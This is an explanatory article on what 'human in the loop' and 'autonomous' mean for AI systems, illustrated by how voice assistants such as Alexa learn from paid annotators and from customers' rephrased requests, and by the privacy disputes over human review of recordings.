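# Human-in-the-Loop and Autonomous AI: Why Deployed Systems Still Depend on People

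## What "autonomous" and "human in the loop" mean

An autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) system senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts toward a goal without a person taking part in each decision. A system has a human in the loop when it cannot complete some step until a person supplies input, a correction or approval. Many AI products depend on people to label data, correct mistakes, take over hard cases, approve actions or carry out the system's recommendations, although researchers have often described AI as the building of autonomous systems. The terms for these arrangements come from control engineering, machine learning and weapons policy, where writers sometimes use them differently.

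A single request to a voice assistant can involve several people. When someone says "turn off the lamp in the hall", software converts the sound into text, matches the text to a command and sends the command to the lamp. Nobody at the company takes part at that moment, but annotators had earlier transcribed and labelled recordings to train the speech model. If the assistant switches off the wrong lamp, the user rephrases the request, and the company may later treat the rephrasing as evidence of an error. In some services, a worker can take over when the software cannot complete a request.

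Opinions differ on which of these people are in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term for people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, which covers both the annotators and the user. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, limit their account to the time when a system is running, which excludes an annotator who labelled recordings a year earlier. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept that people who correct a model while it learns form a loop with it, but add that nobody designs such a loop to provide oversight. The narrower usage seems preferable, because a single term would hide the difference between helping to build a system and being able to stop its mistakes. The assistant needed annotators to recognise the word "lamp", but none of them could have stopped it from switching off the wrong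 one.

### The autonomous agent

The traditional picture of an AI system that needs no people took shape in the 1990s, when researchers began to write about software "agents". One of the best-known definitions comes from Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. *Artificial life meets entertainment* (Maes, 1995) describes autonomous agents as computational systems in a "complex, dynamic environment" that sense and act there autonomously, and so achieve the goals or tasks that their designers set. The definition is partly circular because it relies on the word "autonomously" to explain what makes an agent autonomous.

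Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten existing definitions, including Maes's, and looked for what the examples had in common. Under their own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on; it does so over time; it acts "in pursuit of its own agenda"; and its actions affect what it will sense later. The definition was meant to separate agents from ordinary programs. A payroll program takes in data and produces payslips, but it is not an agent, because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change what it will read next time. A thermostat is an agent, because it switches the heating and then measures the temperature that results. Franklin and Graesser accepted this odd result to keep their definition general.

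Just before their definition, Franklin and Graesser list a further condition, that no other entity has to feed the agent its input or interpret and use its output. This is the paper's plainest statement of independence from people, but the definition itself omits it. Had they included it, a voice assistant would seem to fail, because it waits for someone to speak. One could reply that the speaker is part of the assistant's environment, as warmth is part of a thermostat's. But Franklin and Graesser had already noticed that if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, every program is an agent, even a payroll program. Whether the assistant counts as autonomous therefore depends on whether the user is treated as part of its environment or as part of a larger system in which the assistant is a component that cannot do the job alone.

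People also supply the system's goals, as when someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees. In Franklin and Graesser's account, a software agent's "agenda" consists of goals that some other agent designed into it.

### Advice takers and symbiosis

The idea of a machine that works with people's help is older than these definitions, and about as old as AI. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), by the computer scientist who named the field, proposed a program called the advice taker. It would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, draw immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that took the form of a command. A person could improve its behaviour just by telling it about its situation and what they wanted, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. Ordinary programming gives a machine a sequence of orders, whereas people instruct each other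 mostly by describing the circumstances and adding a few orders. McCarthy wanted the machine to accept this second kind of instruction because it could then combine new statements with the knowledge it already had. The plans also provided for "manual intervention" by people.

McCarthy did not oppose autonomy. His ultimate objective was a program that learns from experience as effectively as a human does. He saw advice as the way to get there, because a program that cannot be told something cannot learn it either. People act as teachers in this scheme, and their role may be temporary.

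J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who turned to computing, gave people a larger part. In the spring and summer of 1957 he kept a record of how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking for information, calculating, and plotting graphs or showing an assistant how to plot them. He once spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. Licklider admitted that he was the only subject, but *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) used the record to propose a division of labour that is still familiar. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between.

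People would also handle events so improbable that nobody had written a routine for them. Licklider remarked that the combined probability of such events is far too high to neglect. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd request, and each turns up once in ten thousand requests. About one request in ten would then be odd in some way, although no single kind would be common enough to justify an engineer's time. This reasoning applies to voice assistants as well as to the military control rooms of his day.

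Licklider distinguished symbiosis from some large computer-centred control systems of his day, in which the operators mainly did what engineers had found it infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" because their builders had aimed at full automation and fallen short. The worker who takes over a voice assistant's hard cases resembles those operators more than the partner in a symbiosis, since the worker does what the software cannot. In 1960, long before voice assistants, health watches or language models, Licklider was already describing this dependence on people as common in large systems. He expected symbiosis to be temporary too, and thought machines would eventually do better than the human brain at most of what it does.

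Both traditions go back to the beginning, but the autonomous one became much better known. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019), based on Subbarao Kambhampati's 2018 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that research on interaction and teamwork with people had received much less attention than it deserved. The field's celebrated achievements either took place far away from people, like the rovers on Mars, or set a machine against them, like Deep Blue at chess and AlphaGo at Go. Part of the reason was a worry about cheating, since a person who takes part may be supplying most of the intelligence, as in the original Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a player hidden inside. Early systems with humans in the loop had used people mostly to make up for the machine's limitations. Kambhampati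 thought this worry had become less serious as systems improved, and that working well with people was a form of intelligence worth studying in its own right. The address is one insider's judgement and does not rest on a count of papers, but it helps explain why a company might prefer not to advertise the people behind its product, since their presence long looked like a sign of failure within the field.

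### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions to an actuator (such as a motor or valve), and the actuator changes something that the sensor then measures. Wilson and colleagues trace the human in the loop to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-authors, which extended such a circuit to include a human operator who could monitor or reprogram the machine. In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop only means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that these two senses have merged, and that a seller can now offer the reassurance of human control when a person merely receives information. They call this "humanwashing". They also argue that there is usually no loop to be in, because a typical decision system takes in information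 from many places and the result does not flow back to them.

We can accept most of this criticism of the metaphor and still keep the distinction engineers use it to draw. Baum and Laux restate it in terms of cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. If the person left the room, the first process would stop and the second would continue. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a separate study of interface design for people who oversee AI, adopts their division and treats it as one of kind, not degree.

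The human is out of the loop when no person can intervene before an action takes effect. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" have been standard in debates about weapons since at least *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a law clinic at Harvard. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input or interaction.

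Whether a person should be in the loop or on it depends largely on speed. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for separate decisions made at long intervals, such as planning a trajectory, because the person has time to evaluate a recommendation before approving it. A supervisor on the loop makes more sense when people may decide too slowly and not every action needs approval. But a supervisor with too little time to act, such as an operator with half a second to stop a weapon, has only a formal power to intervene. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" even with a human on the loop if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference.

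Baum and Laux handle such cases differently. They count a person who must click "approve" each time as in the loop, even if the person clicks without thinking, and ask separately whether that person provides any real oversight. This approach has a practical advantage, because one can usually tell from a system's design whether it halts without approval, but has to watch people at work to find out whether they read before clicking.

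An "autonomous" system may have a person on the loop or nobody. The United States Department of Defense's 2012 directive on weapons, for example, used "autonomous weapon system" to include weapons under human supervision, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted. Writers also disagree about what "in the loop" means. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a human in the loop has two functions: noticing and correcting misbehaviour by "an otherwise autonomous system", and being someone who can answer for the harm. By Baum and Laux's test, however, a person who steps in only when something goes wrong is on the loop rather than in it.

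The same person can be in the loop for some of a machine's decisions and out of it for others, so it helps to specify which decision is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, chooses a way around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and unable to intervene at the moment of braking. If the driver can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, however, they still have some influence, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. They distinguish it from synchronous control, where a person can stop an action in time, and from asynchronous control, where someone reviews a log after the event and changes how the system will behave in future. They count all three as being on the loop. This is a broad use of the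 term, because only synchronous control gives a person any power over the decision about to take effect. For that decision, the other two leave the human out of the loop in the ordinary sense.

People in industry seem to regard these positions as stages. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to having a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and thought companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. These are expectations, and some depend on people gaining confidence in the system, which may not happen.

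### Levels and stages of automation

Three positions are too few for many purposes. In a 1978 report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale, ranging from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Most later writers use the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in a 2000 paper on types and levels of automation. Its levels, in slightly simplified wording, are as follows.

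| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose among them and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among those and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto in time |
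| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Respond afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Ask, then respond |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should | Respond if informed |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Baum and Laux object that the scale presents the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more small increase in the machine's authority, when in their terms it is a move from a gate to a switch. If the operator is away, nothing happens at level 5 until they return, whereas at level 6 the computer acts when the time runs out. A comparable break separates levels 6 and 7, because from level 7 upward a person can no longer stop the individual action and can only deal with its results. The three loop positions therefore correspond to level 5, level 6, and levels 7 and above. At levels 2 to 4, the person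 makes the decision and the computer at most advises.

The scale applies mainly to choosing and acting, but a machine can also automate the steps that come before. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation for each stage independently, so one number cannot describe a whole system.

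A phone navigation app, for example, collects the car's position and traffic reports and estimates travel times without help from the driver. At the decision stage it proposes a route, which is about level 4, since the driver may prefer another. At the action stage it does nothing, because the driver turns the wheel. Whether the app is "an autonomous system" therefore depends on the stage, and many arguments about how much AI products depend on people arise because the speakers have different stages in mind.

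### AI in the loop

At levels 2 to 4, "human in the loop" is a slightly odd description, because the person could do the job without the machine. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop. They begin with two examples.

A video recommender and an AI adviser for physicians both exchange information with people and update their calculations, but the recommender makes the final decision itself, while the adviser leaves it to the physician. People may correct the recommender when it shows something inappropriate, or may feed it bad material on purpose. It takes their input into account and then determines what to show. If a doctor prescribes oral steroids for pain from a diabetic patient's knee injury, the adviser points out the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She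 may answer that the patient is in acute pain and that relief comes first, or she may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. Medical treatment would also continue if someone unplugged the adviser, but there would be no recommender without the AI.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that this difference in control changes where bias enters. A system like the recommender takes on the faults of its historical data and of the people who advise it, some of whom may be hostile, so its designers have to consider how far to trust each adviser. In the system that advises the physician, the data and the model can still be biased, but so can the physician's reading of the output. She may trust it when it agrees with her and dismiss it when it does not. Explanations she can follow therefore matter more in this system than a check on her credibility.

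The two systems also need different tests. Natarajan and colleagues find the usual machine learning measures, such as accuracy, precision and recall, adequate for the recommender. For the adviser, those measures describe only a component. An adviser could be right nearly every time and still not help patients, if it is right mostly about things the doctor already knows. Finding out whether patients do better when their doctors have the adviser requires comparing treatment with the system, or with particular parts of it, to treatment without.

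The argument about evaluation is persuasive, but the classification is less clear-cut than the two opening examples suggest. Natarajan and colleagues sort a dozen tasks into those to automate and those for collaboration. They put fraud detection among the tasks to automate, describing it as AI flagging suspicious transactions and humans confirming them. But if a bank blocks nothing until an employee confirms, the employee can prevent any block, and it is hard to see why the AI should count as the one that decides. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the two types are usually nested. For example, checking whether two drugs interact is a well-defined problem that suits automation, but the diagnosis around it is not. Wilson and colleagues call the distinction useful, but they are wary of calling what a machine does "collaboration". They also think that asking only who is in control leaves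 out a good deal, including the order in which person and machine contribute and how much of the other's information each has access to.

The two papers use "human in the loop" in almost opposite ways. The video recommender is Natarajan and colleagues' model case of a human in the loop, but it fails Baum and Laux's test because videos keep appearing whether or not anyone corrects them. The physician passes that test, since there is no prescription without her, yet Natarajan and colleagues do not want to describe her as a human in the loop. The facts are not in dispute, however, and one can combine the two papers without contradiction by reserving "human in the loop" for a system that must wait for a person, and "AI in the loop" for a decision that belongs to a person whom the AI advises.

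### A spam filter and a watch

A spam filter is plainly autonomous under these definitions. It examines each incoming message, estimates whether it is junk and moves suspected junk to a separate folder without anyone's approval. Franklin and Graesser mention email filtering as a task one might use to classify agents. The user cannot stop the filter from moving a message, but can later open the folder, move the message back and mark it as legitimate, which may change how the filter treats similar messages.

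A spam filter is at roughly level 8 on the ten-level scale, since the user finds out what it did only by looking. Natarajan and colleagues would call it a human-in-the-loop system, like the video recommender, and Baum and Laux would count the user's correction as asynchronous control. Neither description quite covers the rescue of a single message. Baum and Laux's asynchronous reviewer improves future decisions, whereas the user of a spam filter also undoes a past one. How much this helps depends on which effect of the decision is being considered. Many services delete junk mail after a set number of days, so the user is on the loop for the deletion, with days or weeks to intervene. But the user is out of the loop when the message is kept from the inbox, and restoring an invitation the next day does little good if the event was that afternoon.

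The standard measures do not capture this. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 messages are spam, and that the filter moves 190 messages to the spam folder, 180 of which are spam. Its precision, the share of moved messages that are spam, is 180/190, about 95 per cent. Its recall, the share of all spam that it caught, is 180/200, or 90 per cent. Both figures are the same whether the user finds the ten legitimate messages within the hour or never opens the folder. An evaluation of the machine alone can therefore miss what the person contributes, even where the machine decides.

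A watch that warns its wearer of a possible heart problem depends on people at some stages and not at others. It takes readings, analyses them and issues an alert without anyone's approval, so the wearer is out of the loop for that decision, apart from having switched the function on. The wearer then decides whether to see a doctor. The watch only advises on that decision, which makes it a case of AI in the loop. Baum and Laux discuss a similar system in intensive care, which produces early warnings by itself while a clinician can override its priorities or adjust its thresholds. They place that clinician on the loop. The wearer of a watch generally has less power over the alerts than the clinician and less training to judge them, but makes the whole decision about what to do next.

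The watch less clearly meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent, which requires an agent's actions to affect what it senses later, as the thermostat's do. The watch's alert changes its later readings only if the wearer takes it seriously, sees a doctor and gets treatment that works, so the effect depends on at least two people.

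## How people teach voice assistants to understand speech

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant at first learned to understand speech mainly from paid annotators. Amazon later built systems that learn from its customers' behaviour, especially from what customers do after the assistant makes a mistake.

### From sound to reply

A voice assistant handles a request in several steps. A speaker such as Amazon's Echo listens for a wake word, "Alexa" by default, and starts recording when it detects a match. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text. Language understanding software then assigns the text a domain, an intent and "slots". In "Play a song by Taylor Swift", an example from *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), the domain is music, the intent is to play a song, and "Taylor Swift"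 fills the artist slot. Entity resolution matches that name to an entry in a catalogue. Finally, the assistant plays the song, and a text-to-speech system speaks the reply.

Each step can fail, and an early failure makes the later ones go wrong too. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe customers who asked Alexa to play the band Imagine Dragons. The recogniser produced "play maj and dragons", the search found no such artist, and Alexa apologised. In another case the recogniser correctly transcribed "don't play this song again skip", but the language software could not interpret it, although it could handle "thumbs down this song". Customers also make mistakes that leave them with much the same result, such as asking for "bazzi angel" when they want "Beautiful" by Bazzi.

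It is often hard to tell afterwards which step failed. Park and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, had trained annotators examine 1,000 failed requests, 100 from each of ten domains. The annotators blamed speech recognition for 29.8 per cent and language understanding for 14.3 per cent. In 24.8 per cent Alexa had interpreted the request correctly but responded badly, and in the remaining 31.1 per cent the annotators could not determine the cause. (These are not shares of Alexa's errors overall, because the sample gave every domain equal weight.)

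Voice assistants also sometimes start recording when no one has said the wake word. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, a device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and wakes by mistake about once in a million checks. Even this low error rate produces two or three unwanted recordings a month in an average home, or about one in every 100 recordings that Alexa makes.

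### Annotation

Developers build these components from examples that people have annotated by transcribing recordings, labelling their meaning, or grading the assistant's interpretations. To train a speech recogniser, developers pair recordings with correct transcripts and adjust the model until its output comes close to them. A language understanding model needs sentences with the domain, intent and slots already marked. Amazon, in *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*, explains the need for annotation with an example in which Alexa mistook a request for the weather in Austin for one about Boston. The software may have no sign of the error, because it can still return a valid forecast for Boston, but a person who listens to the recording can recognise the mistake.

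Few customers knew about this work until April 2019, when Bloomberg published an account based on interviews with seven people who had done it. According to the version carried by Arkansas Online, Amazon employed thousands of people, some of them contractors, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Two workers in Bucharest said each reviewer went through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or about one every half minute without breaks. Most of the work was dull, such as when one worker in Boston searched the recordings for phrases like "Taylor Swift" and marked that the speaker meant the musician.

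Amazon replied that it annotated only "an extremely small sample" of recordings. This is consistent with the workers' account, since a thousand workers at top speed would review a million clips a day, which could still be a small share of Alexa's traffic. But customers can't learn much from a percentage about how many homes the reviewers heard.

Reviewers also had to transcribe recordings that Alexa had made by accident, so people who had not spoken to the assistant were helping to train it. One of Bloomberg's sources said each reviewer transcribed as many as 100 of these recordings a day. In French, "avec sa" can sound like "Alexa", and the Spanish word "hecho" can sound like "Echo".

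### The recordings controversy

Amazon had told customers that it used their requests to train its software, but not that people listened to the recordings. Its reviewers saw each customer's first name, account number and device serial number, but not their full name or address. Two reviewers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told it was not Amazon's job to interfere. The reviewers, whom Amazon had hired to improve the software, had no power to act on what they heard.

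Apple also had people grade Siri recordings to check whether Siri had understood the request and whether anyone had meant to activate it. MacRumors' *Apple Suspends Program That Lets Employees Listen to Siri Recordings* (2019) reported that Apple suspended the programme in early August 2019. Later that month Apple (2019) apologised and announced that it would stop keeping audio by default, ask users to opt in to sharing it, and let only its own employees listen. The change did not cover written transcripts. MacRumors' *Apple Will Continue to Review Computer-Generated Siri Transcripts Regardless of Opt-In Status* (2019) noted that users could withhold theirs only by turning Siri off.

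Amazon kept human review on by default but let customers refuse it. Business Standard reported in August 2019 that a new notice in the Alexa app acknowledged manual review, which the terms and conditions had not previously disclosed. Amazon told TechCrunch that nobody would review recordings from customers who had opted out of helping to develop new features, but in April it had said that reviewers might still analyse those customers' recordings. Either the practice had changed since April or one of the descriptions was wrong.

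All three companies then faced lawsuits, mostly over accidental recordings. Apple settled for $95 million, and a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in September 2025 (*Lopez v. Apple, Inc*, 2025). It covered people in the United States whose private conversations Apple had obtained or shared after Siri activated unintentionally. Payments came to about $8.02 per device, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, as *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* reported.

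Google settled a privacy lawsuit over Google Assistant for $68 million. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that a judge approved the settlement on 13 October 2026, after about 1.49 million people had filed claims. Buyers of Google devices could expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations Google Assistant had recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. The plaintiffs had alleged, among other things, that Google sent recordings made without consent to outside contractors. Google denied wrongdoing. Earlier in the case, the court had declined to let users whose recordings went to a human reviewer sue as a class. Neither this settlement nor Apple's produced a ruling on whether human review was lawful.

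In March 2026, Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the claim that Amazon had deceived customers who registered Alexa devices. He found that Amazon had disclosed accidental recordings and, since at least 2019, had disclosed that people sometimes reviewed requests. Even if its earlier disclosures about such recordings were misleading, he reasoned, these plaintiffs could not show that human review had injured them, because Amazon had undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the accidental recordings from their accounts. He let several wiretapping claims continue, all from people who lived with an Alexa device that someone else had registered. The plaintiffs asked him in April to reinstate the dismissed claim, and Amazon opposed this in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

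The 2019 policies are largely still in force. Amazon's help page describes human review of "an extremely small sample of requests" and explains how customers can manage the use of their recordings. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that the company stores transcripts by default and may review a subset of them. If users opt in to sharing audio, *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* allows Apple to keep their data for up to two years, or longer if someone has reviewed the interaction. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio.

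### Learning from rephrased requests

Amazon had reasons besides privacy to look for an alternative to annotation. Park and colleagues call annotation labour-intensive and expensive, and add that annotators' guidelines may be out of date. Alexa also receives thousands of new phrasings every day, so a team that corrects them by hand will always be behind.

Customers often correct the assistant themselves. When Alexa says it cannot find "maj and dragons", a customer may repeat "play imagine dragons" more clearly. Implicit feedback is the information about errors that a company infers from such behaviour. Park and colleagues list other signs of error, including interrupting a reply, abandoning a conversation, and beginning the next request with "no" or "I said". Ponnusamy and colleagues class "stop" as explicit feedback, but it seems closer to implicit feedback, because a person who says it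 is trying to end the music, not grade the software.

Ponnusamy and colleagues used such behaviour to build a table of rewrites. When a request is in the table, the system replaces it with a phrasing that is more likely to work and passes that to the language understanding software. To find the rewrites, they divided three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, each a series of requests from one customer to one device with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests.

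The method then replaces each request with the interpretation that Alexa gave it. For instance, "Play despicable me" becomes a music request with the intent to play and the album name "despicable me". Different wordings often share an interpretation, so this step pools evidence that would otherwise be spread over many rare phrases. Even so, about a million interpretations remain.

Each session also counts as a success or a failure, depending on how it ended. It is a failure if the customer finished with "stop" or something similar, or gave up after Alexa failed to handle the request. Every other session is a success, so the log may record a success when Alexa plays the wrong song and the customer puts up with it.

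The sessions together form an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state, and an absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves. The interpretations are the ordinary states, and success and failure are the absorbing ones. The probabilities come from counts of past requests. If 500 of 1,000 requests with one interpretation led directly to a particular other interpretation, the probability of that move is 0.5.

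Suppose phrasing A succeeds 10 per cent of the time, customers rephrase it as B 50 per cent of the time, and it fails the remaining 40 per cent. Suppose also that B succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

| Current request | Next is A | Next is B | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two columns for A and B form a matrix called Q, which holds the probabilities of moving from one request to another in a single step. Its square, Q², holds the probabilities of doing so in exactly two steps, Q³ in three, and so on. Adding them all up, together with the identity matrix I for zero steps, gives

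N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Each entry of N is the average number of times that a session starting from one request passes through another. In the example, a session that starts from A passes through A once and through B 0.5 times on average. The method multiplies each entry by the chance that the request passed through succeeds directly. As replacements for A, A itself scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 and B scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The system chooses the request with the highest score, so it rewrites A as B. For a session that starts from B, A scores 0 and B scores 0.90, so the system leaves B unchanged.

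The matrix is hardly necessary with only two requests and no repetition, but it becomes useful when people take several steps or return to earlier requests. Suppose that half of the failures in the example are really customers who repeat A word for word, so that A leads back to A 20 per cent of the time and fails 20 per cent of the time. Average visits to A then rise to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and average visits to B rise to 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. B's score is now 0.5625 and A's is 0.125.

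The score of 0.45 is the probability that a session starting from A ends in success with B as its last request. The rewrite itself would succeed more often, 90 per cent of the time, if everyone who said A wanted what B provides. The method multiplies that rate by 0.5, the share of customers who moved from A to B, because those moves are the evidence that the two requests mean the same thing. A third phrasing, such as "play pop music", might succeed 99 per cent of the time, but it is not what someone who asked for Imagine Dragons wanted. If only 2 per cent of customers turned to it after A, it would score about 0.02 and rank below B.

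Under this rule, the system will still rewrite requests from customers who never rephrased, on the assumption that they meant B, although they never indicated this. In the example, 40 per cent gave up and 10 per cent were content with what A gave them.

Finally, the method converts interpretations back into words, weighting each possible interpretation of a phrase by how often Alexa gave it. Inverting a matrix with a million rows would be impractical, so Ponnusamy and colleagues solved many small matrices instead. They could do this because about 97 per cent of starting interpretations reach an end state within about five steps. The system refreshes the table every day and drops rewrites that perform significantly worse than the original wording.

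### How well the rewrites worked

Before launch, annotators judged 5,679 pairs of requests and rewrites and found 93.4 per cent of the Markov method's rewrites accurate. A neural network trained on customers' rephrasings scored 55.2 per cent on the same requests. The comparison somewhat favours the Markov method because the sample contained only requests for which it had found a rewrite, whereas the network could attempt any request.

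Ponnusamy and colleagues then ran a test on live traffic for more than two weeks, comparing results with and without the rewrites. Among the Alexa requests that the system rewrote, the defect rate, meaning the share that went wrong, fell by more than 30 per cent. Three months after the launch, 11.8 rewrites made results significantly better for each one that made them significantly worse. These are strong results, although a machine learning model detected the defects and nobody asked the customers whether they were satisfied.

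In one of its losses, the method rewrote a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" as "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such errors arise when a request usually fails for a time and customers ask for something similar instead, so the logs show many successful switches from one album to the other. The system had learned from these switches to substitute the album customers settled for, whereas an annotator would have written down the one they requested.

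### When a rewrite hides the error

When a voice assistant successfully rewrites a misheard request, it also changes the data it will learn from next. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of customers who want the song "Team" by Lorde, which Alexa often hears as "play theme". Customers rephrase the request, and the system learns from them to rewrite "play theme" as "play team by lorde". They then get their song and stop rephrasing. If training on the logs doesn't account for the rewrite, "play theme" appears to work by itself, so the model drops the rewrite. The errors return, customers start rephrasing again, and the cycle repeats.

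Always counting the rewrite as a step in the conversation causes the opposite problem. Suppose "play la da dee" works, but the system wrongly rewrites it as "play lady". Customers complain or rephrase, and the model counts the failure against the original request. The model may then take a long time to recover, or never recover.

The remedy is to weight each rewrite separately. The new model compares cases in which the system rewrote a request with cases in which it didn't, and estimates the probability that rewriting gives better results. The higher this probability, the more the model favors the path through the rewrite over the path that ignores it. It also reduces the rewrite's weight if the customer's next request closely resembles the rewrite, because that suggests the rewrite was close to what they wanted but not right.

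Amazon tested the new model for nearly six weeks in six languages. Defects fell by between 22.7 per cent (German) and 31.2 per cent (French) compared with the older model. The new model works less well for rare or personal requests, which do not provide enough cases to compare. Ponnusamy and colleagues also acknowledge that if a popular rewrite suddenly fails after working for a long time, customers may need to have a comparable number of bad experiences before the model stops using it. They rely on other safeguards that update more often to limit the damage.

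### Assistants built on language models

Newer assistants produce their replies with large language models, which first learn from vast amounts of text. Developers then usually ask raters to read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions guide further training of the assistant. Users can give similar judgements by pressing buttons to approve or reject a reply.

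Implicit feedback is harder to interpret in a long conversation than in a request for a song. If someone asks for a summary and then says "make it shorter", the first attempt may have been bad, or the person may be refining what they want. A user can also be very pleased with a false answer, whereas someone who asks for a lamp to be turned on can usually see whether it worked.

Companies still want users' voice data. *How Alexa is listening*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that Amazon wants to train Alexa+, its newer assistant, on voice commands. In 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had kept recordings from leaving some Echo devices. Only 0.03 per cent of customers had used it, according to PC Gamer's *Don't panic! The 'Do Not Send Voice Recordings' option Amazon just removed*, and Amazon moved them to a setting under which it receives recordings but does not save them.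 ZME Science reported that Amazon told USA Today it was focusing on privacy controls that work with generative AI in its cloud. In August 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Amazon's updated privacy notice disclosed that the company may use personal information to develop generative AI models. Apple allows itself to fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition models on transcripts from users who opt in.

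### Unpaid teachers

In two projects, annotators no longer taught the system but still tested it. Ponnusamy and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their system learns "without any manual annotation" and "without requiring any human in the loop", but annotators checked its rewrites before launch, and Amazon kept sending them a sample every week. Park and colleagues similarly argue that their method raises minimal privacy concerns because it needs no human annotation, but they used expert annotators to evaluate it.

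Amazon's customers had taken over the work of teaching its voice assistant. Park and colleagues trained one of their models on more than 8 million pairs, each made up of a failed request and a rephrasing that succeeded. An annotator who produced 1,000 pairs a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 32 years to produce that many. Customers produced them without pay while trying to get the assistant to do what they had asked.

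Customers who teach Alexa by rephrasing their requests are not in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, which requires that the process would stop without them. Alexa rewrites a request without waiting for the customer to confirm it, because Ponnusamy and colleagues considered the question itself an annoyance. A customer who says "stop" is on the loop, but only for that song. The learning process does need customers as a group, since the table of rewrites would gain no new entries if everyone gave up rephrasing. But no individual customer can approve or refuse a rewrite, and most will never know that it exists. It seems clearer to say that the system depends on its users than that they are in its loop. Paid annotators are in much the same position, except that they know they are teaching the system.

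It is less clear whether users have agreed to teach. People who register an Alexa device accept terms under which Amazon may use their data to improve its services. Fortune (2019) explained to readers how to stop being "an unwitting A.I. trainer", which took several steps through the app's menus. Customers who choose not to have their recordings saved also lose Voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking. However, customers benefit from one another's corrections. A few seconds spent repeating "imagine dragons" may spare many other people the same trouble, and learning from logs can reduce the number of recordings that a stranger has to hear.

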